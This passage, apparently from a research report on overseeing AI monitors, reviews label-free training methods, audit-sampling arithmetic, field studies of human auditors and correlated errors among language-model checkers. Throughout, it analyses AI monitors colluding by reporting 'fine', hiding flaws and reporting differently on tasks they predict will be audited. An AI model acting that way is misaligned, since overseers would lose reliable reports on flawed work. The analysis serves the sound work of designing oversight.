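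### Adding correct answers for some questions

The simplest remedy is to label some of the questions with their correct answers. The model gets a reward of 1 for matching the label on those questions and 1 for matching the vote on the rest. A label acts as a trusted report, so this method combines spot checks with peer comparison.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, tested such mixtures on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The scores are average percentages on six mathematics tests:

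| Training questions | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| 45,000 with votes | 38.2 |
| 1,000 with labels | 39.4 |
| 1,000 with labels, 3,000 with votes | 39.2 |
| 1,000 with labels, selected votes from 3,000 | 42.6 |
| 4,000 with labels | 43.1 |
| 4,000 with labels, selected votes from 12,000 | 45.6 |
| 45,000 with labels | 45.5 |

Adding 3,000 votes to 1,000 labels improved the score only when the researchers used the labels to decide which votes to trust. Their method, TRAPO, first trains on labelled questions alone. It tracks how often attempts at each labelled question are correct, and how often attempts at each unlabelled question agree with the vote. It then adds the unlabelled questions where agreement changes over time much as accuracy does on the labelled ones. In a separate test that used 30% of the votes, selecting them this way gave a score of 41.8, compared with 39.7 for selecting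 them at random.

Yang and colleagues say that TRAPO matched full labelling with 10% of the labels. TRAPO used 4,000 labels, about 9% of the 45,000 that the fully labelled model used, but they cover 25% of TRAPO's own 16,000 questions. The score was 44.1 with 12.5% of those questions labelled and 45.9 with 50%.

The number of labels seems to matter more than the share of questions they cover. With 500 labels, the score was 39.1 when they covered half of 1,000 questions, 41.0 when they covered a quarter of 2,000, and 41.7 when they covered an eighth of 4,000. The score rose because TRAPO had more unlabelled questions to choose from.

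### The comparison at 0% and 10%

*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of rewarding answers to unlabelled questions, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and difficult mathematics problems. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents the same comparison with identical mathematics scores. The papers also share authors, so they count as one result.

| Reward on unlabelled questions | No labels | 10% labelled |
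|---|---|---|
| Matching the majority vote | 42.7 | 43.2 |
| Matching answers from a slowly updated copy | 40.9 | 41.6 |
| High probability of the whole answer | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| Low uncertainty about each word | 37.2 | 39.2 |
| High confidence across possible words | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Votes selected by TRAPO | – | 43.8 |
| Votes selected by GeoMin | – | 47.9 |

The model scored 29.5 before training and 46.7 after training with every question labelled. Labelling 10% of the questions added at most 2 points to any of the five simple methods, and only half a point to majority voting.

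GeoMin, the best method, uses the labelled questions to learn how the model's internal activity differs between correct and incorrect attempts, then keeps a vote if the attempts behind it resemble the correct ones. It found 88.5% of the correct votes, compared with 12.3% for TRAPO. GeoMin's score rose gradually as more questions were labelled, from 44.2 with 1% labelled to 46.9 with 5%, 47.9 with 10% and 48.4 with 20%, with no sign of a threshold in this range.

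Much of GeoMin's success came from the labels alone. Without the stage that uses unlabelled questions, its score fell by 1.7 points to about 46.2, still 3 points above the simple mixture of labels and votes. The comparison isn't exact, because GeoMin also gives extra weight to labelled questions on which correct and incorrect attempts look alike inside the model.

*DE-Venus* also includes a test outside mathematics, in which a model predicted credit limits for loan applicants using 500 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones. If the score from the labelled cases alone is set to 100, adding majority votes on all the unlabelled cases lowered it slightly, to 97, even though a third of the cases had labels. Adding only the votes selected by TRAPO raised the score to 111, and adding only those selected by GeoMin raised it to 114.

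### Choosing which questions to label

Wang and colleagues asked which questions an overseer should label if it can label only 20% of them. A label is most useful where it would change the training signal most. It changes nothing if the vote is already right, and otherwise its value depends on how much the rewards based on the true answer differ from those based on the vote.

An overseer can't calculate this difference without the true answer, so their method, CARE, estimates it. One small classifier predicts which votes are reliable, and a second predicts where a label would make the most difference. CARE trains on the most reliable votes, requests labels for the most valuable questions and discards the rest. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model:

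| Training data | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% labelled at random, votes on the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% labelled, chosen using true answers, votes on the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% labelled by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All labelled | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling a random 20% of the questions did not prevent the collapse, and scores were about the same as with no labels. On logic puzzles, the smallest model scored 3.6 with votes alone, 6.4 with 20% labelled at random, 21.0 with CARE and 20.9 with every question labelled. In mathematics, CARE needed labels for 40% of the questions before the smallest model matched its score with full labelling.

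When Wang and colleagues discarded the votes and trained only on the labelled 20%, every method they compared except CARE did better than it had with the votes included. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's theorem about peer comparison is similar, but it concerns participants who choose their reports strategically. Wang and colleagues' models did not choose theirs strategically, yet unfiltered peer comparison still made the trusted data less useful.

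The published shares also understate how much training relied on labels. For the two larger models, CARE kept votes on 25% of the questions and discarded 55%, so labels covered 44% of the questions it trained on. For the smallest model, they covered two-thirds. TRAPO kept so few votes in the GeoMin comparison that, by the same reasoning, labels must have covered more than 40% of its training questions. GeoMin kept most of the correct votes, so its 10% is closer to the true share.

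The scores also leave out some of the damage from collapse. Yang and colleagues used a separate set of test questions to pick the best version of each model during training, and Wang and colleagues also aimed to maximise the best version's score. To stop training before a collapse, an overseer would need trusted answers beyond the labels used in training.

### Frozen and trained verifiers

Another possible remedy is to have a verifier check the majority answer. In Pan and colleagues' method, CoVerRL, one model answers questions and verifies answers without labels. It attempts each question 32 times and checks up to eight of the attempts that gave the most common answer. If most of those fail, it drops the question. As a verifier, the model learns to accept the most common answer and reject the rarest, training on equal numbers of each.

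This training worked despite the imperfect votes. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy as a verifier rose from 56% to 81% on one mathematics test. The share of wrong answers it caught rose from 22% at the start of training to nearly 50%, while it rejected only about 5% of correct ones. Across four tests, the model scored 38.7 after revising answers that failed the check, compared with 33.0 for majority voting.

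When Pan and colleagues left the verifier untrained, the average score was about 33.5, hardly better than majority voting. They concluded that a frozen verifier can't provide useful feedback. But this verifier was poor at checking to begin with, and it was the same model in a different role, so it probably shared many of the errors it was meant to catch. The result is therefore weak evidence about a frozen model that is independent and good at checking.

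A trained verifier can fail more severely. Pan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by combining majority voting with an existing method that did not balance correct and incorrect examples. The verifier ended up rejecting almost everything, right or wrong, and the model's final accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero. The verifier was strictly uninformative, because its verdicts no longer depended on the work it judged. Pan and colleagues blame the imbalance, though the failed method also used a different training algorithm.

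A related failure resembles the silence in the worked example. When Pan and colleagues turned off the model's extended reasoning, its checks shrank from more than 500 tokens, or word fragments, to almost nothing within 100 training steps. It began to give bare verdicts such as "The answer is correct", and it became a less accurate verifier.

### Letting proofs decide the reward

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, used a checker that the model's training could not change. After each vote, their system tries to prove the most common answer in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. If the proof succeeds, attempts with that answer earn the reward. The researchers tried several rewards for cases in which it fails. The scores are averages over nine tests of mathematics, programming and general abilities:

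| Reward | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no proofs | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proofs, nothing if the proof fails | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proofs, majority vote if the proof fails | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proofs, rarer answers favoured if the proof fails | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

The models did about as well with the last proof-based scheme as with true answers. When a proof fails, this scheme slightly penalises the most common answer and favours the better-supported of the other answers, so the model keeps exploring alternatives.

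Using the majority vote after a failed proof appears worse than having no proofs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to rewarding answers that have just failed a check. Under their formula, however, the two schemes are identical, because the most common answer earns 1 whether or not the proof succeeds. The gap must therefore come from differences between training runs or a detail outside the formula. The 7-billion-parameter model trained under the mixed scheme scored zero on two difficult competition exams but 91% on school-level word problems, so testing only on easy tasks can miss a collapse.

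Only 84.5% of the answers the checker accepted were correct, mainly because the system can mistranslate a question into Lean. For a language model used as a judge, the figure was 76%, and training on its verdicts gave scores of 34.0, 30.9 and 41.6, little better than majority voting. These results suggest that a fixed checker can work if it is accurate enough. They do not show what share of questions it must check, because the system attempted a proof for every question.

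### What a 10% share could mean for monitors

These researchers compared scores at chosen shares of labels, such as 10% or 20%, and none looked for the smallest share that prevents collapse. Their models also lost no reward for thinking longer, and when effort carries no penalty, the spot-check formula gives a threshold of zero. This fits with GeoMin's gradual improvement as the share of labels rose from 1%, since its labels had to teach the model but did not have to offset a penalty for effort.

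If an overseer mixes spot checks with unfiltered peer comparison, free effort doesn't help as much. In the worked example, it lowers the share of checks needed for a lone monitor to gain by leaving a silent group only from 72% to 63%. It is therefore unsurprising that random labels failed at 10% and 20%, although the mechanism differs. Hidden checks affect a monitor's reports on every task, whereas a label on one mathematics question helps correct a wrong vote on another only if the model learns something general from it.

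This difference could make labels more effective for monitors. Always reporting "fine" is a single habit, so punishing it on labelled tasks should weaken it on unlabelled ones too. But a wrong vote does more damage when monitors can report only "fine" or "flawed" than it does in mathematics, where many answers are possible. If five of eight verdicts are wrong, the vote rewards those five and gives nothing to the three correct ones, so all eight rewards are wrong. In mathematics, a wrong vote still correctly withholds rewards from most of the other wrong answers.

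Labels for monitors would also contain more errors than answers to mathematics problems do. In a separate experiment, *DE-Venus* tested labels with error rates from 10% to 90%. Errors that matched the model's own mistakes were harder to deal with than errors it was unlikely to make. When a model sometimes gives the wrong answer on the label, it is rewarded and learns to give that answer more often. If it never gives that answer, it earns no reward and learns nothing from the question. Human auditors who overlook the same kinds of flaw as the monitors would therefore do more harm than one would expect from their error rate.

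No model in these experiments was trying to mislead, and the methods that worked best relied on wrong votes looking different from right ones. Silent monitors agree completely on every task, flawed or not, so the pattern of agreement that TRAPO uses would be the same for both. GeoMin uses the model's internals instead, but a monitor that never examines the work has formed no judgement for GeoMin to detect.

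## How many human audits are needed, and what audits have achieved

The number of audits an overseer needs depends on what the audits are for. Finding out whether a monitor misreports takes about the same number of audits however many tasks there are. To remove its incentive to misreport, the overseer usually has to audit a certain share of tasks, so the number of audits grows with the monitor's workload.

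### How many audits it takes to find a false report

Suppose a share *d* of a monitor's reports are false, and a person audits *n* reports drawn at random. Each audit lands on a true report with probability 1 − *d*, so all of them do with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one false report is therefore

1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*.

For a 95% chance of auditing at least one false report, the number of audits *n* must be at least ln 0.05/ln(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of reports that are false. That means 59 audits if 5% of reports are false, 299 if 1% are, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. Dividing 3 by *d* gives a good approximation.

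The total number of reports does not appear in the formula. It matters a little when the total is small, because an auditor who never draws the same report twice gradually uses up the true ones. If *D* of *N* reports are false, the chance that all *n* audits miss them is

(1 − *D*/*N*) × (1 − *D*/(*N* − 1)) × … × (1 − *D*/(*N* − *n* + 1)).

The number of audits that gives a 95% chance of finding a false report is then:

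| Total reports | 5% false | 1% false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 57 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 294 |
| 1,000,000 | 59 | 299 |

*Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019), which deals with European rules for testing measuring instruments, likewise notes that batch size matters only when the batch is not much larger than the sample.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses an approximation to the finite version when it checks that nobody has removed nuclear material from a plant. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the approximation requires at most three more checks than the exact calculation. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017) gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. The agency wants to detect the loss of 75 kg, which might be enough to build a bomb.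 A thief would have to replace at least 15 assemblies with dummies to get that much, so checking five at random gives a better than even chance of finding a dummy.

The agency starts with the harm it wants to prevent and works out how many false items would cause it. An overseer who does the same may find that the number of audits needed depends on the total number of reports, because a fixed number of false reports is a smaller share of a larger total. Random audits are good at detecting frequent false reporting but poor at finding rare false reports. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, calculate that auditing each item with a probability of 10% catches at least one of 50 bad items more than 99% of the time, but catches a single bad item only 10% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten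 false reports among a million, an overseer would need about 259,000 audits.

A clean sample also cannot prove that there are no false reports. NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, makes the same point about inspecting shipments for pests. After 299 audits without a false report, an overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of reports are false, but almost 10,000 in a million could still be false.

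### Allowing for mistakes

Auditors sometimes overlook flaws too. If an auditor recognises a false report with probability *r*, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − *rd*)^*n*. An auditor who recognises 80% of false reports needs 74 audits instead of 59 when 5% of reports are false, and 373 instead of 299 when 1% are. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) finds the same relationship in inspections for nuclear warheads in space. As long as inspectors sample only a small fraction of objects, doubling the recognition rate raises the chance of detection as much as doubling the sample does. But the formula assumes that auditors miss flaws at random. If they never recognise a certain kind of flaw, extra audits will not reveal it.

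Honest monitors also make mistakes, so one false report is weak evidence of collusion. In the worked example, an honest monitor is wrong on 10% of tasks, and 29 audits would turn up at least one of its errors 95% of the time. The overseer therefore has to compare how often monitors fail to report flaws. An honest monitor fails to report a flaw on 3% of tasks, and a silent monitor on 30%. If the overseer audits 20 tasks and fails any monitor with three or more unreported flaws, a silent monitor fails 96% of the time and an honest monitor 2% of the time.

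Milder neglect is much harder to establish. A monitor that skips a tenth of its tasks misses flaws on 5.7% of all its tasks, and distinguishing that rate from 3% with similar reliability takes roughly 600 audits.

A stopping rule can reduce the number of audits. The overseer could audit ten tasks, pass the monitor if it has missed no flaws, and fail it if it has missed three or more. After one or two missed flaws, the overseer would audit ten more tasks and fail the monitor if the total reached three. A silent monitor still fails about 95% of the time, but an honest one needs fewer than 13 audits on average instead of 20. ISO (2022), the international standards body, publishes two-stage audit plans that work in a similar way. They also allow smaller samples where the auditor already has reason for trust, which is risky with strategic monitors because they may build trust to exploit it.

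The overseer has to set the sampling rule beforehand and select the sample at random. Whoever runs the monitors may want the results to look good, and could secretly draw several samples and publish the best. For a set of 1,000 items with ten bad ones, Karamuk and colleagues calculate that a 10% sample misses all the bad items 35% of the time. With five secret draws, the chance that at least one has no bad items rises to 88%. They would require the data holder to commit to the full set before a public source of random numbers determines the sample.

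### What rate deters misreporting

In the worked example, with flat pay for unaudited tasks, the threshold share of tasks to audit was 25%. It fell to 2.5% when the reward for accuracy was ten times as large, and to 0.25% when it was a hundred times as large. For a monitor with a million tasks a year, those shares come to 250,000, 25,000 and 2,500 audits. If an auditor can re-examine 20 tasks a day and works 250 days a year, the audits would take 50 people, five people, or one person for half the year. The overseer must also keep to the audit rate it has set, which the inspection game showed to be difficult.

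Far fewer audits are enough if a single review can trigger a large penalty. Suppose the overseer audits 20 of the million tasks (0.002%) and imposes a penalty when it finds three or more missed flaws. A monitor that stays silent on every task saves 50,000 in effort, but its chance of failing the review rises from 2% to 96%. A penalty of about 53,000 outweighs the saving. If the reward for each unaudited task is 1, this penalty equals the reward for about 5% of the year's work. Stopping the monitor from skipping even a few tasks would take a penalty of about 101,000, because a slight increase in missed flaws raises the chance of failure only a little. This scheme works only if the prospect of losing that much affects the monitor's behavior, whereas the earlier scheme needs no single large penalty.

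If a monitor wants flaws to pass, the overseer also has to consider the stakes of each task. As before, a monitor that has found a flaw has reason to report it only when the chance of an audit is at least *G*/(*S* + *G*), where *G* is its gain if the flaw passes and *S* is its reward for a correct report under audit.

Suppose *S* is 100, and *G* is 1,000 on 0.1% of tasks, 10 on 5% and 1 on the rest. A single audit rate for all tasks would have to be 91%. If the overseer sets the rate by the stakes, it audits 91% of the most dangerous tasks, 9% of the middle group and 1% of the rest. The average is about 1.5%, or 15,000 audits per million tasks instead of 909,000.

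*Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) develops this idea for security checks, setting each item's chance of inspection by what the inspector knows about it. The IAEA also adjusts its effort to the danger. According to Geist, it aims for a 90% chance of detecting the loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but a 50% chance for low-enriched uranium. Sampling by stakes depends on the overseer judging the stakes correctly. If the overseer mistakes a dangerous task for a routine one, the monitor can hide a flaw with only a 1% chance of an audit.

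### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The closest field evidence on checking the checkers comes from Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative with the state regulator over two years. Of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, they randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

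Under the old system, audit reports revealed little about actual pollution. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of collecting the required samples, so some auditors were probably not measuring anything. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. When independent engineers measured the same plants, 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

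The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within two weeks. Auditors knew the rate but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

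False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties, which were rarely severe for plants slightly over the limit but often included closure warnings or cutting off electricity for plants more than ten times over it.

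Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. Auditors who knew they might face a back-check at one plant also did not become equally honest at plants where they expected none.

The researchers introduced the four parts as a package, so the trial cannot show how much the back-checks achieved alone. Readings were already higher under the new system in the first year, when inaccurate auditors faced no stated penalty. They jumped again when the accuracy bonus began, although the researchers had not randomised its timing. The trial also did not compare different back-check rates, so it cannot show whether 10% would have been enough.

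The researchers' cost estimates suggest that the bonus could not have worked alone. Measuring properly cost an estimated 26,000 rupees extra per audit, while the gap between the highest and lowest pay was only 17,500. An auditor who considered only that year's pay would have done better, on average, by inventing the readings. Many auditors were presumably also worried about losing their certification or their place in the scheme, or preferred to do the job well once the fee covered its cost.

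The bonus rewarded auditors for being more accurate than their peers, which would be dangerous to copy for AI monitors. If all the auditors had been equally careless, half would still have received the top rate. An overseer should instead compare each monitor's accuracy with a fixed standard.

The regulator made parts of the package permanent. According to the research funder 3ie, it adopted rules in January 2015 that assign plants to auditors at random and have other people double-check the auditors' work.

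### Village roads and public purchasing

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied the effect of raising the chance of a government audit from the usual 4% or so to 100%. The trial covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money, typically about $8,900 each. Before construction began, officials in 283 villages learned that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

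To measure corruption, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, checked local prices and asked workers about their wages, then compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. In villages without the extra audits, about 28% of the money for the roads was missing. The audits reduced this by about eight percentage points. Villages audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for their audit, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself.

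Even when an audit was certain, about 20% of the money went missing. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly missing receipts or improper tendering, which rarely proved theft. Prosecutions were also rare. Audits had the most effect where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose. In terms of the detection formula, an audit rate of 100% has little effect if the auditor seldom recognises wrongdoing or can't act on it.

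Some misconduct may also have moved into hiring, since the auditors examined only accounts and construction. Under the extra audits, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road; the overall rate among households was 30%. Olken considers this suggestive evidence of a switch to favouritism, though officials might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

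*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) studied the effect of a higher audit risk in Brazil. The federal audit agency randomly chose 120 municipalities and told their mayors that it would audit 30 of the municipalities a year later, a risk of 25%, compared with about 5% for other municipalities. The higher risk reduced the share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing by about ten percentage points, roughly half its level in the other municipalities. This was a larger proportional fall than in Indonesia, from a much smaller increase in the audit rate, though the two studies measured corruption differently.

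The same audits had no detectable effect on health care, even though 22% of households in municipalities with a lower audit risk said they had been unable to see a doctor when they needed one. Zamboni and Litschig point out that purchasing leaves documents and that officials can face fines or prison for breaking the rules. Health workers risk only their jobs and can dispute a patient's claim that the clinic was closed. The audits also made no difference to fraud in a cash benefit programme. Such fraud was already uncommon, probably because neighbours and local administrators could see who qualified.

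The researchers could not rule out that officials moved their corruption to funds the federal auditors did not cover, or waited until the risk fell again. But they found that spending and purchases followed much the same pattern in both groups, which makes a large shift less likely.

Results elsewhere suggest that the effects of audits can fade. Zamboni and Litschig cite a study from Puerto Rico in which audits shortly before an election cut corruption by about two-thirds, but later audits found no lasting difference. When Buenos Aires began to compare what its hospitals paid for basic supplies, prices fell by 15% at first and were 10% lower nine months later. An Indian scheme to record nurses' attendance worked briefly but had no effect after 18 months, because administrators undermined it.

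### What carries over to AI monitors

An overseer of AI monitors can learn more from each audit than a regulator can. Dozens of separate firms audited plants in Gujarat, and back-checks on one firm revealed little about the others. Copies of one AI model tend to behave alike, so the overseer learns about as much from 299 audits spread across a thousand copies as from 299 audits of one copy. But the sample goes out of date when the model changes. A monitor retrained every week would need about 15,500 audits a year to maintain the same assurance.

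Pooling audits can also hide a problem that affects only one kind of work. A monitor might report well on most code but never examine changes to passwords or payments. The IAEA divides nuclear material into groups of similar items and samples each group separately, and an overseer could do the same with tasks. If 5% of the reports on one kind of task are false, 59 audits of that kind would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Doing this for 100 kinds of task would take 5,900 audits, regardless of the total number of reports.

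Unlike a regulator dealing with an inspector, an overseer can retrain a monitor on audit results. This can change the monitor directly, whether or not penalties affect its behavior. The mathematics experiments used hundreds or thousands of labels for retraining, many more than the 20 audits that reveal a completely silent monitor. An overseer who audits just enough to detect a problem may therefore have too few examples to correct it.

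Withdrawing the model is a larger penalty than anything the Indonesian villages faced, but it can also hurt the overseer. A company that relies on one monitor for millions of tasks may hesitate to switch it off after a failed review, and the threat won't deter the monitor if it predicts this. Keeping a tested replacement ready would make the threat more believable.

People can also respond to an announcement before seeing any audits, as the Indonesian officials did. A monitor in training learns mainly from audits that affect its rewards, so training might have to include far more audits than the threshold implies. After training, a monitor with fixed weights can respond to an audit policy only if its instructions or records mention it. Human officials sometimes learn from experience too, and *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* found evidence that Brazilian mayors adjust their view of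 the risk after audits of their own municipality and its neighbours.

The contrast between purchasing and health care in Brazil suggests that monitors should leave evidence that an auditor can check. A bare verdict of "fine" is hard to check, like a health worker's claim that the clinic was open. If the monitor also has to record which parts of the code it examined and which tests it ran, an auditor needs fewer audits to tell an honest mistake from a failure to look. The hiring of relatives in Indonesia suggests that auditors should sometimes check parts of the work they normally ignore, such as how serious the monitor says a flaw is.

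If an AI monitor could predict which tasks a person would audit, it could report differently on those tasks than on the rest, much as the Gujarat firms that worked under both systems reported differently under each. No sample of audited tasks would then show how the monitor reports on unaudited ones.

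## Whether checkers are independent and hard to recognise

Most of the threshold shares so far are based on the assumptions that a checker's mistakes are unrelated to those of the monitors it checks, and that monitors cannot tell which tasks or partners will expose them. But language models share many of their mistakes, even when different companies train them. The overseer has more control over whether monitors can recognise these tasks and partners, because that depends largely on when and how the overseer chooses what to check.

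### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On the first, pairs of models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. On the second, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company matched somewhat more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies.

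*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Across 130 models, mistakes overlapped more as models became more capable, after accounting for the overlap expected by chance given each model's accuracy. Nine models also judged written answers without seeing the correct ones, and they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

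If monitors can report only "fine" or "flawed", two that are wrong about the same task always give the same answer. The important measure is therefore how often they are wrong about the same tasks. The correlation between two models' errors measures this, and is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a formula from survey sampling, *k* models with an average correlation of *r* are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, or about 2.2 for these nine. Extra models add little, because the formula can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6 here. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent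 errors would have produced fewer than one. Some pairs were ambiguous, but even on the 179 where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes.

Other tasks give correlations from about 0.3 to 0.9. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers product labels for online shops, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested whether four models and 136 people could tell real photographs, such as those of damaged goods, from AI-made ones. The studies measure errors differently, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

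| Task | Same model or family | Different models | Person and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relating sentences (Kohli) | 0.44 | 0.39 | – |
| Product labels (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 0.34 | – |
| Numerical estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 0.91 | 0.59 | – |
| Forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | – | 0.77 | – |
| AI-made photographs (Tan and colleagues) | – | 0.66–0.84 | 0.26–0.34 |

Comparing checkers two at a time can still understate how often all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs implied. This was only 17 problems, so the true rate could be from 3% to 8%.

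Checkers do not always share errors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.12 across 62 tasks, while those of a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. However, 62 tasks is a small sample, and the best models are usually the most alike. An overseer would do better to measure the correlation among its own checkers than to rely on a published figure. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 items, so a few hundred trusted reports might give a rough correlation, though they would show little about rare cases in which all the checkers fail together.

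### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of flaws, as in the worked example, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. The chance that both miss a given flaw is

0.1 × 0.1 + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09*r*.

| Correlation | Flaws that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% |
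| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |

Two runs of one model on numerical estimates correlate at roughly 0.9, and at that correlation a second checker adds almost nothing. A majority vote does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

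Shared errors also change what monitors learn to report, which the threshold share doesn't show. Suppose the overseer rewards monitors for matching a component and gives them a flat reward on other tasks. The threshold share is then 31% when errors are independent. When errors have a correlation of 0.39, an honest monitor matches the component 89% of the time instead of 82%, and the threshold share falls to 22%. Honesty becomes easier to sustain because the monitor is now rewarded for many of its mistakes.

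The effect is worse for a kind of flaw that the component usually misses. If the component misses 80% of password-handling flaws, a monitor that finds one will match the component 20% of the time by reporting it and 80% of the time by saying "fine". The monitor therefore earns more by hiding the flaw, and extra checks by the same component strengthen that incentive.

### Frozen models that fall behind

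A frozen model is the easiest component to maintain, but the AI system that produces the work keeps changing. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured the effect in a model that generates images and judges how well they fit a written description. They trained the model on its own judgements and tracked quality with separate scoring models.

When they froze the judge, its scores still rose while the outside scores fell. The correlation between the two dropped from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point. When the judge instead shared its changing weights with the generator, training damaged the judge as well. On a fixed set of good and bad images, its chance of ranking the good one higher fell from 81% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models, where a model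 that grades its own work during training can drift towards approving everything.

Updating the frozen judge did not help for long when the updates came from its own verdicts. Over five rounds, its best agreement with the outside scorers fell from 0.50 to 0.19. Chen and Pan got much better results from a mixture. They froze the judge after a short warm-up and used outside scores for one image in 16, concentrating them where a still-changing copy of the judge had moved furthest from the frozen one. On two benchmarks, this beat using outside scores for every image. The result is encouraging for using a small share of trusted scores, but looking at an image took the judge no effort. The outside scorers were also frozen models, and could develop the same problem over longer training.

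In the language-model study *J-Zero* (2026), a frozen judge stopped separating good answers from bad once the model it was judging reached its level. In another, *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), the error rate of a verifier that received no updates rose as the model it checked improved. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also found that weaker overseers succeed less often against stronger systems. An overseer therefore has to replace or retrain its frozen checkers from time to time. The checkers remain non-strategic as long as the new training rewards accuracy against trusted data and never rewards agreement with the monitors.

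It is hard to know when to replace a checker. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) points out that as a model masters part of a task, audits of its latest work reveal less about the checker for that part. If 30% of the model's work is flawed, 100 random audits include about 30 chances to see whether the checker catches a flaw. If improvement brings the share down to 1%, the overseer needs 3,000 audits for the same 30 chances. Testing the checker on a fixed collection of flawed work avoids this problem, but the collection will not contain the new kinds of flaw that a better model makes.

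### Separately trained models and people

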